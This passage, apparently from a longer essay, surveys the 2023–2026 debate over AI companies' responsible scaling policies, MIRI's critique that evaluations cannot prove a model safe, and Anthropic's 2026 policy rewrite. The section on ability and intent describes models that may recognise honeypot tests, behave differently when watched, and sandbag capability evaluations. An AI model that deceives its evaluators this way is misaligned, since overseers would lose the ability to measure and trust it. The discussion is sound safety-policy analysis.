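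- Rules with loopholes might work as an honour system, so that the people most worried about the risk left the field to the least worried.

He gave two examples to show how much depended on the details. He thought that if the US Congress, with broad public support, passed a moratorium on training runs beyond the current state of the art, it would probably be good even without international enforcement. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if officials enforced it inconsistently and the next president was likely to cancel it. He held both opinions with little confidence.

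Karnofsky thought responsible scaling policies were a good compromise because people who disagreed with him about the risk could support them too. Supporters could agree that certain conditions would justify a pause without ruling out others, and campaigners could tighten the conditions later. He also thought that good regulation would be very hard to design, and that companies' first attempts would teach regulators something. He said the policies would not be enough without regulation, which should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, defended Anthropic's later rewrite of its policy and repeated that neither version could keep risks low on a voluntary basis.

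Paul Christiano, who had helped METR work out the idea, made a similar case. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) thought that the safest action in an ideal world would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared. But he considered the current risk low enough that a company could defensibly continue if it had a good enough plan for noticing danger and reacting to it. He doubted the benefit of pausing large training runs in the West alone, without a pause on new chips, because developers elsewhere would carry on and Western companies would catch up faster later with better hardware.

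Christiano expected the policies to make regulation easier, because they would show lawmakers what companies already did and establish that serious precautions can be necessary. He would have had significant reservations if he thought they would make it harder. He also said that the expected risk was large enough for a sufficiently competent state to regulate at once, without waiting for companies to go first.

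He praised Anthropic's policy for setting its ASL-3 threshold early, and thought the threshold was well over 90% likely to trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. But he called the tests rough and wanted outside audits of Anthropic's security. Anthropic's own board could change the policy, and he wanted someone independent to approve any changes.

### How much safer would a very good policy be?

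Christiano estimated that a very good policy, implemented effectively, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. He expected that clear signs of dangerous abilities would appear before any catastrophe, and that realistic requirements would lead companies to either manage the danger or stop.

One reader found this estimate wild. The reader thought the outcome depends mostly on how hard alignment is, that alignment is probably either easy enough to solve with normal effort or far too hard for it, and that a pause of a few years would rarely make the difference. The reader forecast that even a strong international treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe only from about 60% to about 50%.

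Christiano replied that he was assuming international coordination too, and that a very good policy would in effect require a much longer pause if alignment turned out to be extremely hard. He admitted he didn't know whether governments could keep up such a pause even if they had the evidence, but he thought they were much more likely to manage it with good safety standards and clear evidence of danger than without them. He added that tests don't have to classify every system correctly, as long as they identify more than 90% of the unsafe ones.

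The reader's estimate of how much strong regulation might reduce the risk changed only a little, from a factor of about 1.15 to about 1.25. They had found the same disagreement that separates MIRI from most of its critics, over how hard alignment is. If alignment is nearly impossible at anything like the present speed of AI development, a conditional pause helps only if it turns into something like MIRI's halt.

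Christiano was also uneasy about the name. If the risk starts at 10%, his tenfold reduction leaves 1%, and he thought people could reasonably complain that private companies causing a 1% risk of extinction are not being "responsible". He feared that the word might give a false sense of security. Joe Collman, a commenter on Hubinger's post, objected more to "scaling". He pointed out that a "responsible fishing policy" implies that people will go on fishing, and proposed the name "responsible training and deployment policies" instead.

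### Could Anthropic's own conditions have forced it to stop?

Defenders mostly described what a good policy could do, while critics looked at the only one that existed, Anthropic's. In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, Akash Wasil complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, for how long, or what would allow it to resume. A defender of the policy replied somewhat angrily that Wasil could not have read it, since Anthropic had promised to stop whenever it fell behind on the safeguards for the relevant level and had listed those safeguards.

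Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, agreed with Wasil. He argued that the conditions for continuing to train an ASL-3 model were a list of security measures that Anthropic could carry out whenever it decided to spend the money. He could not see a realistic situation in which Anthropic wanted to continue but was unable to. He compared this to OpenAI's promise to devote a substantial share of its computing power to alignment research, which he said it would be misleading to call a conditional pause.

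The defender replied that Anthropic had to finish the security work before it had an ASL-3 model, so training would have to wait if the work was late. The defender granted that this was a relatively weak commitment and that a great deal depended on the rules for ASL-4, which Anthropic had not written. Another reader noticed that Anthropic had promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment", and asked whether delaying a release while training continued would be enough. The defender answered that training and release had separate conditions. Someone opened a prediction market on whether Anthropic would ever pause for security reasons.

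In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Habryka and Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood Research, called Anthropic's policy an IOU on the most important questions (2023). Their dialogue describes this as probably acceptable, on the assumption that good policies would follow. One of them would have preferred a series of frank interviews asking Anthropic's leaders why they were building a technology that they thought had a decent chance of killing everyone.

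Habryka was right about the 2023 text. If a company can meet a condition by hiring security engineers, the condition sets a deadline, and a company that plans ahead will never have to stop. To resemble the pause Karnofsky wanted, the policy needed a condition that money alone couldn't satisfy. Christiano thought ASL-4 might have one. Anthropic's early guidance for that level included security against determined states, which he expected to be extremely difficult, and a positive case that the model was safe, which would need new science. So whether Anthropic had committed to a pause depended on a part of the policy it hadn't written yet.

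### Soares's verdict

Before its AI safety summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government asked seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) to describe their safety policies in nine areas. Soares published his assessment on 31 October in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*.

The government's first area was "responsible capability scaling". Soares wrote: "There is no responsible scaling of frontier AI systems right now." He argued that any technical work that brings smarter-than-human AI closer carries an unacceptable level of risk. He still thought it was good for companies to start naming the conditions under which they would pause, as a first step towards the sane policy of not moving towards the precipice at all. He thought a race between companies that name such conditions would also be a disaster,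 but a more dignified one than a race between companies that never admit the problem.

He had few objections to the other eight areas. He thought testing models was at least harmless and sometimes useful, mainly because it might show sooner that a shutdown was necessary and might slow the race a little. He thought red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model, would be central to the work if anyone were in a position to solve alignment, but he didn't think anyone was. He wanted companies to protect their models' weights, and wanted somebody to say outright that humanity could not survive if companies kept publishing weights indefinitely. He supported reporting to governments and labelling AI-generated material because both could help governments learn who was building AI and whether they were taking basic precautions. He considered monitoring misuse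 and filtering training data reasonable but minor.

Soares disliked the request for research to "identify and address the emerging risks". It made him picture a company monitoring its language model for risky behaviour, fixing what it found and carrying on. He thought anyone who paid careful attention would probably conclude eventually that the whole modern approach to AI can't scale safely to superintelligence. He wanted the government to allow for that conclusion.

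Soares also asked what would happen if the policies worked as intended, with the tests triggering and the leading companies saying they couldn't safely continue, while small research groups were not far behind. A promise by one company, or even seven, would do nothing to stop those groups. Soares wanted governments to have a plan for that situation, and he considered this and several other government measures more important than anything in the companies' own policies.

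### Reversing the default

Soares's most specific criticism was of the default in Anthropic's policy, under which the company scales up unless its test results require it to stop. He thought the situation would look much less dire if developers said they would not scale any further unless they really needed to, and published the signs that would show they needed to.

The difference is clearest when a test gives an unclear result. Anthropic's 2023 policy put a model at ASL-3 for autonomy if it succeeded at 50% of a set list of tasks that a system would need to copy itself and survive. In a comment on Christiano's post, someone who had helped draft the testing method explained that a model needed to succeed only 10% of the time to pass a task, and that testers should spend about $1,000 of computing on each task.

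Suppose a model passes 40% of the tasks. Some testers believe better prompting would raise its score above the threshold, while others believe it passed several tasks by luck. They have no time left to resolve this before the company is due to start the next training run.

| Test result | Anthropic's 2023 rule | Soares's reversed default |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly over the line | Stop until the ASL-3 security measures are ready | Stay still |
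| Unclear, as in the example | The model counts as ASL-2, so continue and test again later | Stay still |
| Clearly under the line | Continue and test again later | Stay still, unless a published sign shows a real need to scale |

Under Anthropic's rule, the testers' doubts don't hold the company back, because a model below the threshold remains an ASL-2 model. Under Soares's rule, the company would stay where it is while the testers took as long as they liked to settle those doubts. Even a clean test would not entitle the company to train a bigger model, since showing that a step is probably safe doesn't show that anyone needs to take it.

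Soares did not specify which signs would justify scaling. They could have included the emergency that Anthropic makes an exception for, a reckless rival. If the default were not to scale, such an emergency would be one of the few reasons to scale at all.

One weakness of the proposal is that a company that wants to scale can define its needs broadly. For example, every company except the leader could say that its competitors are ahead. Outsiders would then have to argue about whether the company's needs were real, which is no easier than arguing about whether its tests were strict enough. Christiano raised a more practical problem when a commenter asked him to move the burden of proof onto developers. He agreed that unknown dangers were a valid concern, but said that nobody can move the burden of proof by fiat, and that critics would first have to convince the companies or governments in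 question. He thought specific policies helped with that, since people can argue with a specific promise more easily than with a vague assurance.

Soares's version is mainly useful for showing how far the existing policies were from what MIRI considers cautious. He did not suggest that any company was about to adopt it.

### The grades

Soares judged that none of the policies was close to adequate and that all of them implied huge and unnecessary risks for civilisation. He wrote that he would have given every company an F, although "some get a much higher F grade than others." He left out Inflection because the government had added it late.

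Matthew Gray, who had read the submissions more closely, gave his own ranking in the same post. Soares presented both rankings alongside one by reviewers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a research centre in Cambridge.

| Company | Soares | Gray | CFI reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | Joint 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | Joint 1 | Joint 2 |
| DeepMind | 3 | 3 | Joint 2 |
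| Microsoft | 4 | 4 | Joint 2 |
| Amazon | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The CFI reviewers checked whether each company had supplied what the government asked for, while Soares and Gray took on the harder question of whether the policies were any good. This probably explains why OpenAI did better with Soares and Gray. Gray thought OpenAI's plan to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years was wildly unrealistic, but he greatly appreciated that the company had acknowledged the problem and made a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

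Soares ranked Anthropic slightly above OpenAI because Anthropic seemed to take the possibility of ASL-4 models more seriously. Gray couldn't rank one above the other. OpenAI had not yet released its own policy, which it was calling a Risk-Informed Development Policy because a model's abilities can improve dramatically without any increase in scale. Gray expected the comparison to depend mostly on that document.

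Soares and Gray also disagreed about DeepMind. In an earlier draft, Soares had ranked Microsoft above it because he thought DeepMind was steering the discussion towards short-term problems such as bias. Gray pointed out that DeepMind had mentioned the risk of a model helping someone make a biological weapon, while Microsoft had never mentioned biological, nuclear or other catastrophic risks. Soares moved DeepMind up, but he still described its submission as "low-content corporate platitudes" and thought Microsoft came closer to endorsing the right general ideas, so his text doesn't match his ranking very well.

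Gray admitted that there wasn't much to evaluate. He wondered whether it mattered that one company offered up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another offered up to $20,000. He thought Anthropic and OpenAI seemed the most serious about releasing models safely, but that neither could match Amazon's long experience with security. He concluded that judging the companies properly would require looking at what they had done and said elsewhere. This is a good reason not to read much into the order of the table. The judgement that every policy failed rests on MIRI's argument about superintelligence, so a better-written submission would not have changed it.

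### Gray's critique of Anthropic's policy

Gray had published a longer and friendlier critique three days earlier under his LessWrong name, in *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP*. He disclosed that a housemate and several friends worked at Anthropic and that he and his spouse held a financial stake in OpenAI. He praised Anthropic for promising to manage its finances so it could afford a pause, and for making one named person responsible for keeping the commitments, which seemed to him to be real. He also thought scaling with such a policy was substantially better than scaling without one.

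His main objection was that testing can show an ability is present but never that it is absent, and that an ability might appear suddenly. His other objections concerned how the policy worked as a pause.

Anthropic could determine a model's safety level only after training it, so it would handle a new model under ASL-2 security while its staff were still finding out whether the model needed ASL-3 security. If it did, the upgrade might come too late. Gray suggested that news of a pause could leak, and that thieves could then learn that Anthropic had a dangerous model it had not yet secured.

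A commenter replied that the safety margin in Anthropic's tests already dealt with this, and that it was an engineering problem because Anthropic could make the tests as sensitive as it liked. Gray thought margins helped, but that a model would still cross the line at some point, and he wanted the company to have the stronger security by then. He asked whether Anthropic should go ahead if its researchers thought there was a 10% chance that the next fourfold increase in compute would produce a model that their tests put at ASL-3. He didn't think the answer was obvious, or that the policy answered the question.

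The problem grows if the company takes the same chance repeatedly. If each step carried an independent 10% chance, a company that went ahead four times would have about a 34% chance of crossing the line with the weaker security in place. Building ASL-3 security before the first of those steps would remove the problem, but the company would have to spend the money earlier than the tests required. Gray asked for a milder form of the reversed default, in which a company that isn't sure which level applies assumes the higher one.

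Gray also criticised Anthropic's use of search engines as the baseline for measuring danger. If dangerous information became easier to find, a model could give it out and still count as safe, so a company might gain from the information spreading. He suggested fixing the comparison at what was available in a past year, such as 2021. He added that a search engine may record a suspicious search and pass it to the police, so a chatbot could make the world less safe by repeating facts that are already public.

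Finally, he worried that the policy might handle the move from ASL-2 to ASL-3 well and then fail at ASL-4, after its early success had convinced everyone that the system worked. When the commenter said no better plan was available, Gray answered that he was moderately optimistic about plans to "just stop". He was not yet convinced that scaling until tests showed a need to stop was dramatically better than stopping now.

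Hubinger had responded to similar objections in the comments on his own post. He agreed that nobody could yet test models for safety, as opposed to ability. He thought companies could handle sudden jumps by testing the next model repeatedly during training and strictly limiting how much bigger it could be than the last one they had checked. He argued that this would work if abilities grew even slightly continuously. He conceded that an extremely abrupt jump would be a problem, but thought one unlikely. MIRI thinks an abrupt jump is a serious possibility, so his answer will reassure only people who already expect gradual progress.

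### Would a weak policy mislead governments?

Wasil's strongest complaint was that the posts by METR, Anthropic and Hubinger would give politicians much too favourable an impression of responsible scaling policies. He thought a good policy would name the tests, the scores that would trigger a stop and the safeguards that would follow, and give reasons to believe the safeguards would work. He saw something closer to a request to trust the company to work it out later. He also disliked the suggestion that people who wanted a moratorium were unrealistic. He argued that the chance of getting a moratorium depends partly on what influential people say about it, so Anthropic and METR made one less likely each time they called the idea unrealistic.

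Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given him some grounds for this. On a podcast on 6 October, Amodei described an indefinite pause as an extreme position that didn't make much sense to him, and said that Anthropic's plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary".

Another participant defended METR and Anthropic, arguing that writing a good policy was a hard open problem and that nobody else could do much better. Wasil agreed that it was an open problem. He replied that if no one can write a good enough policy, campaigners should tell governments so, and should say that the world might need to pause for decades.

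Simeon Campos, who founded the nonprofit SaferAI, made the charge more harshly. He compared Anthropic's policy with a general international standard for managing risk and said the policy left its thresholds underspecified, had no process for finding risks that weren't already listed, and included an emergency exception that destroyed the commitments. A commenter on Gray's post who had worked in high-security biology laboratories liked the comparison with biosafety levels but feared that voluntary promises would let politicians appear to have acted.

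These critics were not speaking for MIRI, but Soares's post contains a milder version of their complaint. He wrote that companies' behaviour matters more than their written answers, and he wanted independent experts to estimate how dangerous each company was so that nobody had to take the company's word for it.

When a commenter wrote that the worst outcome would be policies that look adequate to governments but are not, Hubinger answered that he definitely shared the worry and had written the post partly to put more scrutiny and pressure on the companies. He was happy that people were making strong demands. He agreed with Wasil that a moratorium, a worldwide limit on computing power or a licensing system would be great, and said he did not think responsible scaling policies were sufficient. He wanted governments to make the policies compulsory and, ideally, stricter than the companies' versions.

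Readers pointed out that his title gave a different impression. Hubinger explained that he meant the policies were the most effective way he knew to bring about a pause, and one of the readers asked why he had not called the post that.

People also argued about what defenders of the policies should tell the public. Under Christiano's post, one person wanted his view that a global pause would reduce risk further to be publicized as loudly as possible. Another compared this to requiring climate scientists to call for the end of capitalism, on the theory that ending it would solve the problem if somebody could do it with a magic button. A third replied that people can say both that one policy would solve the problem and that another is more likely to happen. Karnofsky and Christiano had done this. Anthropic and METR had been much less direct in the documents that politicians were more likely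 to read, although METR edited its text that month to make clear that it still wanted regulation.

Karnofsky considered the risk of misleading governments fairly low. If politicians wanted to go beyond what companies supported, he reasoned, they would treat the companies' rules as a minimum. If they didn't, industry standards that included a pause under some conditions would be a major gain. This argument treats politicians' ambitions as fixed before they saw the policies, whereas Wasil's point was that the policies might make them less ambitious. Neither had evidence at the time about how politicians would react, since Anthropic's policy was only weeks old.

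They did agree that the policies needed government backing. A reader who returned to Hubinger's post at the start of 2025 thought its title was wrong about voluntary policies but might be roughly right about policies that governments enforced through international regulation.

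## Can tests tell a company when to stop?

A responsible scaling policy can stop a company only if somebody notices that a model has crossed a threshold. Gray objected in 2023 that tests can never rule an ability out, and a year later MIRI's Technical Governance Team developed this objection in detail. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists what has to be true before a reassuring test result counts as evidence of safety. Barnett and Thiergart then separated the jobs that evaluations can do from those they can't in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024).

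Neither author wants companies to stop testing. They think evaluations help researchers understand AI, warn society about what is coming and give governments something concrete to discuss. They object to companies using the results as their main reason for believing it is safe to continue.

### Lower and upper bounds

Suppose testers ask a model to break into a computer system. If it succeeds, they have a lower bound on its ability, because they know it can do at least that much. If it fails, they know only that it failed with those instructions and those tools. To conclude that the model is harmless, they would need an upper bound, a level of ability it can't exceed whatever anyone does with it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't provide one, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have found everything a model can do.

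Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model. Testers can improve their instructions, train the model further on the task, or build scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it check its work and try again. In one set of cybersecurity tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the flaws of a common type. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. A company that took 5% as the model's limit would have greatly underestimated what the model could do.

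Other researchers describe the same problem. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the testing organisation Apollo Research has observed that models which fail without tools often succeed once testers use better methods. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) recommends that companies publish their results as lower bounds and disclose how they elicited them. It also concludes that limiting who can use a model is a rational hedge if a company can't know what other people will get out of it, which favours the companies' approach.

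Barnett and Thiergart accept that a weaker kind of assurance may be possible where the danger is human misuse, because testers then need to find only what an attacker could get the model to do. Testers can gain an advantage over attackers by using versions of the model that have had no safety training, or by training it specifically for the dangerous task, while the public gets only monitored access. This advantage disappears if the company publishes the model's weights or somebody steals them, so the safety argument depends on keeping the weights secure. Barnett and Thiergart expect testers to outperform amateurs but perhaps not states, and they think it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 were missing something important.

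No such comparison is available for a model that acts on its own, since the model might use abilities that no tester had found. Barnett and Thiergart therefore judge each assumption separately for the two dangers:

| What has to be true | If people might misuse the model | If the model might act on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Testers have thought of every way it could cause harm | Perhaps justifiable with expert help, though harder against a state | Much harder, because the model may notice ways that people miss |
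| A model that fails the practice task would also fail the real one | Perhaps justifiable, if testers understand the threat as well as attackers do | Unclear how anyone could justify it |
| Testers have brought out enough of the model's ability | Perhaps justifiable, if testers have better access than attackers | Unclear how anyone could justify it |

Companies have not always justified their methods even for the easier column. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company a score of 50% for its reasoning on elicitation. The company listed suitable methods, including additional training and tool use, but did not show that its effort would match an attacker's.

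Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that test questions may closely resemble questions from the model's training, and that real tasks are messier than a test environment. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that success on a practice task may not carry over to the real one, but they are mainly concerned with tests that make a model look safer than it is. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the limitations of testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a model has a hidden dangerous ability. MIRI's argument about upper bounds can therefore show that a company lacks good grounds for calling its model safe, but showing that the company should stop requires MIRI's separate argument about superintelligence.

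### Ability and intent

The thresholds in responsible scaling policies mostly concern what a model can do, and less what it would try to do. This makes sense while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, whatever they try to do. Once a model might be able to cause one, safety depends on its propensities, meaning how it tends to act.

Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody has even a theoretical method for measuring these. Testers sometimes use "honeypots", situations where a model could do harm and apparently get away with it. Misbehaviour in a honeypot is important evidence, but good behaviour is much weaker evidence, since a capable model may recognise a test and act differently elsewhere. It might also do badly on purpose when testers measure its abilities.

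Some researchers have proposed training a model on the dangerous task to bring out any ability it is holding back. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work where people can supply examples of the task done well, as they can with known security flaws. It can't work for an ability that no human has, because there would be no examples to train on.

Hubinger had hoped in 2023 that researchers would invent a test of intent in time. Barnett and Thiergart left that possibility open. They limited their claim to "the current paradigm", by which they meant judging a model from its observed behaviour, so the claim would not cover a reliable method of reading a model's goals from its internal workings.

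### Predicting the next model

A company sometimes has to decide whether a model is safe to make before training it, because somebody might steal the finished model, or the model might cause harm while the company is using it internally. Companies therefore test for precursors, which are weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. If a model lacks the precursors, the company assumes that the next model, trained with somewhat more computing power, won't have the dangerous ability.

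Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this reasoning. Some, such as adequate elicitation, also apply to existing models. The most important new ones are that a model can't acquire the dangerous ability without the precursor, and that the gap between the two is large enough for a test to fall within it. They grant that a model will probably learn basic programming before it learns to write code with a cleverly hidden back door. But they say researchers understand too little about how abilities arise to be confident that precursors come first in general.

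The gap could be smaller than the company expected, so that the dangerous ability appears before the next scheduled test. The two abilities could also appear together because both depend on something else the model has just learned. A better elicitation method could reveal both at once in a model the company had already tested and considered safe.

A company could answer these doubts with a record of accurate predictions. Barnett and Thiergart reply that nobody has such a record yet, and that there may be too few generations of models to build one before models become dangerous. They are more hopeful about tracking everything that makes models more capable, including computing power and better algorithms and data, provided that developers report it honestly.

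They want regulators to require developers to publish these assumptions, justify them and submit the justifications to outside experts. Development would have to stop if tests revealed an unacceptable danger or if the justifications were inadequate. For high-risk systems, the experts would have to judge that the assumptions hold "with very high probability". They present this as a practical measure for transparency, but its effect would be much more drastic, because they also say that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions. A regulator who agreed with them would have to halt work on every high-risk system.

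A regulator could ask for explicit assumptions without setting a standard that high. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a "Validity Case", in which developers must support their claims and limit how far anyone relies on them. Assessors would also consider how serious and how reversible an error would be, and what alternatives exist. Under this standard, action can be justified without ruling out every other explanation of a test result. Whether a company could continue would depend on how bad the assessors thought the worst error could be, which is also at issue in the dispute over superintelligence.

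### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a company tests its model every time the model's effective compute doubles. It expects a warning ability to appear first, and the dangerous ability only after a further eightfold increase in effective compute. This gap is the safety buffer, and three tests always fall inside it because an eightfold increase is three doublings. Each test has a 20% chance of missing a warning ability that is present.

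If three tests each have a 20% chance of missing and their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so three mediocre tests together would make a fairly good alarm.

But suppose there is a 10% chance that the testers have a blind spot that makes every test miss, perhaps because nobody on the team knows the method that would bring the ability out. If they have no blind spot, each test independently has an 11.1% chance of missing. A single test still misses about 20% of the time, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 ≈ 0.2. The chance that all three miss, leaving the company with no warning, is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³, or about 10.1%. That is almost thirteen times the 0.8% chance when all misses are independent.

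| Tests inside the buffer | Misses are independent | 10% chance of a shared blind spot | Tests always miss together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, because the buffer was really only twofold | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3, as planned | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 6, because the company tests twice as often | 0.006% | 10.0% | 20% |

Each figure is the chance that the company gets no warning. Testing twice as often makes a warning almost certain if the misses are independent, but hardly helps if the testers share a blind spot. If the dangerous ability appeared after only a 1.4-fold increase, there would be about an even chance that no test fell inside the buffer, however good the tests were.

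Misses are probably correlated, because a company tends to reuse its tasks and methods. GPT-4 Turbo's early score was low because of the scaffolding, so repeating the same test would have given much the same result. To lower the chance that every test misses the same thing, a company needs testers who use different methods. Barnett and Thiergart recommend that outsiders test a model first, the company then run its own tests, and the outsiders review those tests and follow up. They want the outsiders to have the same access to the model as the company's staff.

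Anthropic's actual figures left less room for error than the invented ones. Its 2023 policy set a sixfold buffer and required a test after every fourfold increase, which guaranteed one test inside the buffer. A second test would fall inside it only about 29% of the time, assuming the warning ability is equally likely to appear at any stage between tests. The tests every three months could add another if training was slow.

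Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a more general model of the problem. They estimate a system's danger by the highest level of danger that any test has detected, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. The chance of missing a threshold that the system has passed is e<sup>−A</sup>, where A is the total sensitivity of the tests covering the levels between the threshold and the system's true level. If A is 1.6, the chance of a miss is about 20%. As the system improves, A grows and a miss becomes less likely, but only if tests exist for the higher levels. Otherwise the estimate stays the same while the system becomes more dangerous.

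Bova and his co-authors recommend dividing money between tests near the current level of ability and tests for much more severe dangers. They warn that competition between companies could leave both underfunded. Their model assumes testers can place all dangers on a single scale, a considerable simplification, and it doesn't estimate how good any company's tests are.

### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

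The best evidence on how thresholds work in practice comes from Anthropic, the first company to adopt them. In February 2026 its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* announced a rewrite of the policy and explained what had gone wrong with the old one. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but Anthropic could not tell whether they had passed it. It said the science of evaluation was not developed enough to settle the question.

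Anthropic gave biology as an example. Its models now passed most of the tests that it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not enough to make a strong argument that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported an extensive trial in a physical laboratory to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

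Anthropic's announcement links to the paper on the trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which had come out six days earlier. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five laboratory tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people judging the results did not know which group each participant was in.

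The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference far from statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells, by 68.8% to 55.3%. That difference fell just short of significance among all participants, but was significant among those who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also tended to get further through the intermediate steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

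AI may still have helped, because so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data were compatible with AI lowering a novice's chances by about a quarter or more than doubling them.

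This uncertainty is a serious problem for a policy built on thresholds. The trial made nearly the same comparison as Anthropic's 2023 threshold for biology, but its interval was too wide for a company to decide whether the increase was substantial. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. They tested novices, some of whom hardly used the AI models, and did not test skilled attackers or models with specialised tools.

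The models soon went out of date, as Anthropic complained. In November 2026 a team from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND published a reanalysis of the participants' conversations with the AI models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) found that the mid-2025 models had often given wrong advice, including on steps that required no manual skill. Models available in 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes and coped better with poorly written questions. The team suggested that later trials could find a larger effect, but only a new trial can test this.

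Anthropic's experience supports MIRI's view that a test can't show a model is safe, since a large and careful experiment could not rule out a substantial effect even for models that were already out of date. It fits the two MIRI papers less well on lower bounds, which Barnett and Thiergart had treated as the easy part but which Anthropic was also having trouble with. Its models were passing written tests of biological knowledge, but the trial found that such success may overstate the help that novices get in a laboratory, so these quick tests may have made the models of 2025 look more dangerous than they were.

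Part of the trouble was that the thresholds are hard to put into words. The new policy sets one for models that speed up AI research, and Anthropic had to clarify its definition in April 2026, five weeks after publishing it, because readers found the wording unclear.

### Acting before the tests are clear

Defenders of responsible scaling can reply that a company doesn't need a definite answer if it takes precautions while it is in doubt. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 as its first model under ASL-3 safeguards and said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. By then, Anthropic's rules required the stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. Gray had asked for a rule of this kind in 2023.

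The tests also gave Anthropic some warning. It had judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 safeguards, but had acknowledged that models in the near future might. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started preparing the safeguards in anticipation, and it had them ready for its next major model, Claude Opus 4. This is modest evidence against MIRI's pessimism about forecasting, but it doesn't show that the company could predict when a dangerous ability would arrive, since Anthropic never established that Opus 4 had one.

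Anthropic's safeguards included classifiers, which are automated filters that monitor conversations and block a narrow class of material about weapons. The company also added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how quickly data could leave its systems, which make it harder to steal large files such as a model's weights. Anthropic later said that its policy had pushed it to develop these protections and that other companies had adopted similar filters, linking to OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 as an example. OpenAI's own framework has also led it to rate models as more dangerous, up to a Critical rating for cyberattack for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

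This record supports the defenders on one point. Imprecise tests led companies to spend money and effort on safety before anyone had proved that a model was dangerous, and a company that had waited for proof would have done less. Barnett and Thiergart's advice is partly consistent with this, since they want "red lines" set much more conservatively than would be necessary if evaluations were reliable. But when a test result crosses one of these lines, they want development to stop until the company can make a principled case for safety, whereas Anthropic responded to its doubts about Opus 4 by adding safeguards and releasing it.

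Adding safeguards is a reasonable response to an unclear test if effective safeguards exist and the company can afford them. Anthropic said its ASL-3 measures met both conditions, but that some measures planned for higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cited a RAND report saying that the highest standard of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable states, was "currently not possible". If a test is unclear at a level where no adequate safeguard exists, the cautious response would be to stop.

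A company then has a strong reason to decide that its model has not reached that level. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the website of the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy. The old rules had encouraged Anthropic not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would bring very costly safeguards or even a pause. An ambiguous test makes it harder for a company to resist that temptation and for outsiders to notice if it gives in.

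Barnett and Thiergart had warned in 2024 that when a test result required a halt, people might argue that the science of evaluation was too immature to justify one. Anthropic's argument in 2026 was somewhat different, because the company did apply the stronger safeguards to models it was unsure about. But it also said that its uncertainty had weakened the public case for industry-wide action, and it dropped its promise to pause before reaching the levels where that promise would have been hardest to keep.

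## What happened to the companies' promises to pause?

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its responsible scaling policy took effect. Yudkowsky wrote that he would probably have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy, and asked people to notice that he had been "right to call it empty". Whether he was right depends on what Anthropic had promised, what it did while the promise lasted, and what happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work, although Anthropic no longer had a general rule requiring it to.

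### One rule in three versions

The versions are easiest to compare by what each required Anthropic to do if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready.

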